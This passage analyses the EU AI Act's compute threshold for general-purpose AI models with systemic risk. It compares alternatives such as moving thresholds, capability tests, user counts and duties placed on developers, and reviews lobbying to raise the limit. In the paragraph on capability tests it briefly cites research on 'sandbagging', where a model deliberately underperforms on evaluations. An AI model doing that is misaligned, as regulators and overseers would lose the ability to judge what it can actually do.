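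Heim and Koessler's case is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. Kumar and Manning summarise it as using compute as an *initial filter* to pick out models for closer examination. Developers can measure compute before release, outsiders can check it, and it tends to rise with capability and so with potential risk. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) report in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that Heim and Koessler also accept that compute would become less useful as a filter if more of it stopped producing better models.

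A crude filter is acceptable if little happens to a model before someone reviews it. EU law imposes the duties first and then lets the developer object, and Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act expects such objections to succeed only "exceptionally". Heim and Koessler's defence therefore suits a reporting rule like President Biden's better than the EU's presumption.

Evidence since 2024 supports both sides. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3 performed similarly to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about a tenth of the training compute, which kept it below the EU threshold. Hooker had this kind of case in mind. Epoch no longer tries to infer the compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because compute and scores may be related differently in those models.

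On the other hand, DeepSeek released V3 about six months after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the companies that set new records are still mostly those with the most compute. Compute still seems to be a fairly good guide to which models will first have a new ability, but it is a poor guide to which models have that ability a year later.

One reason is distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's answers. Meyers and colleagues argue that the small model may inherit the large one's risks while staying far below the threshold. They explain that the Commission treats the small model as part of the original only if the same developer made both. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a project supported by Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in how the Act treats models. Their argument about distillation, however,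 would if anything bring more models under the rules.

### Other triggers

The threshold could move automatically if it were set at a fraction of the largest training run so far, such as a tenth. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would then exceed it, in the middle of the range that the Commission's experts wanted, though the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. The number stays steady because it depends on how evenly the available compute is divided among developers, not on the total amount.

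If training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25. Only four of the 25 models on Epoch's list that have compute figures would clearly exceed it, and GPT-4 would not be among them. But if the estimate for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of three, the threshold would be wrong by the same factor, so a regulator would need the developers' own figures.

A single very large training run could also exempt every other developer's models. If one company used 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise above every model on Epoch's list, although none of them would have become safer. To avoid this, Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the general trend in frontier compute. They also worry that companies would time their announcements to move the threshold, and that developers couldn't plan ahead.

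**Tests of capability.** Regulators could test what models can do instead of measuring how much computing went into them. This would have covered DeepSeek-V3. But developers can't run the tests until the model exists, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model score badly. Erben and colleagues cite research on "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. Scores also depend on how the tester phrases the questions, and failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. A score that combined a broad set of tests would be harder to manipulate, but it would have the same weaknesses as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

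Meyers and colleagues prefer a threshold based on number of users to one based on compute because user numbers are easy to measure, hard to game and independent of how developers build their models. Such a threshold makes sense for risks that grow with exposure, such as bad medical advice. It would be a bad way to find a model that could help a few people make a weapon, and it gives no warning before release.

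**Duties tied to the company.** A law could regulate developers instead of classifying each of their models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists "developer-focused governance" among the possible responses to the threshold's problems, and California already uses company revenue to decide who has the heavier duties. Regulators would have fewer cases to assess, since the 33 models on Epoch's list come from only 12 developers. They would also less often need to decide whether a modified model is a new one, or which model a batch of artificial data belongs to.

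Lawmakers would still need a rule for choosing which companies to cover. A revenue threshold would miss well-funded start-ups with little revenue. Annual spending on research computing might work better, since it includes experiments and synthetic data regardless of how the company divides them among its models. But few companies publish that figure, and a rule of this kind would not cover a small firm that distilled a dangerous model from somebody else's.

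### Requests to raise the EU threshold

Companies' objections to compute criteria have softened since the negotiations over the Act. Google rejected such criteria altogether in October 2023. In June 2025 Microsoft accepted compute as the most practical measure for the time being, but wanted the threshold raised to 10^26, if possible before the duties began that August. Microsoft's German subsidiary made this request to the German economics ministry in a paper titled *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The paper is in the German parliament's lobbying register under *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024).

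Microsoft argued that a threshold of 10^25 would cover less capable models than legislators had intended. It gave no count of models and did not cite Epoch or anyone else's forecast, although both projections were already public and would have helped its case. Microsoft developed none of the 33 models on Epoch's list, but it sells access to other developers' models and adapts some of them.

Microsoft also wanted capability tests to be an optional alternative to the threshold. It didn't want to rely on them entirely because, it admitted, benchmarks saturate quickly and lack common standards. But if developers could choose between the two, each would pick whichever exempted its model. Making the tests compulsory for models near the threshold would avoid that.

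France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported revising it too, so calls for change don't come only from people who want less regulation.

On Epoch's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have cut the number of covered models in mid-2025 from 33 to two, plus any of the eight without compute figures that turned out to be large enough. Both Mistral models on the list (1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra would have been exempt. Two is well short of the 10 to 20 models that the Commission's experts had in mind, which suggests that 10^26 was too high for 2025, even if Kumar and Manning's forecast makes it look about right for 2026.
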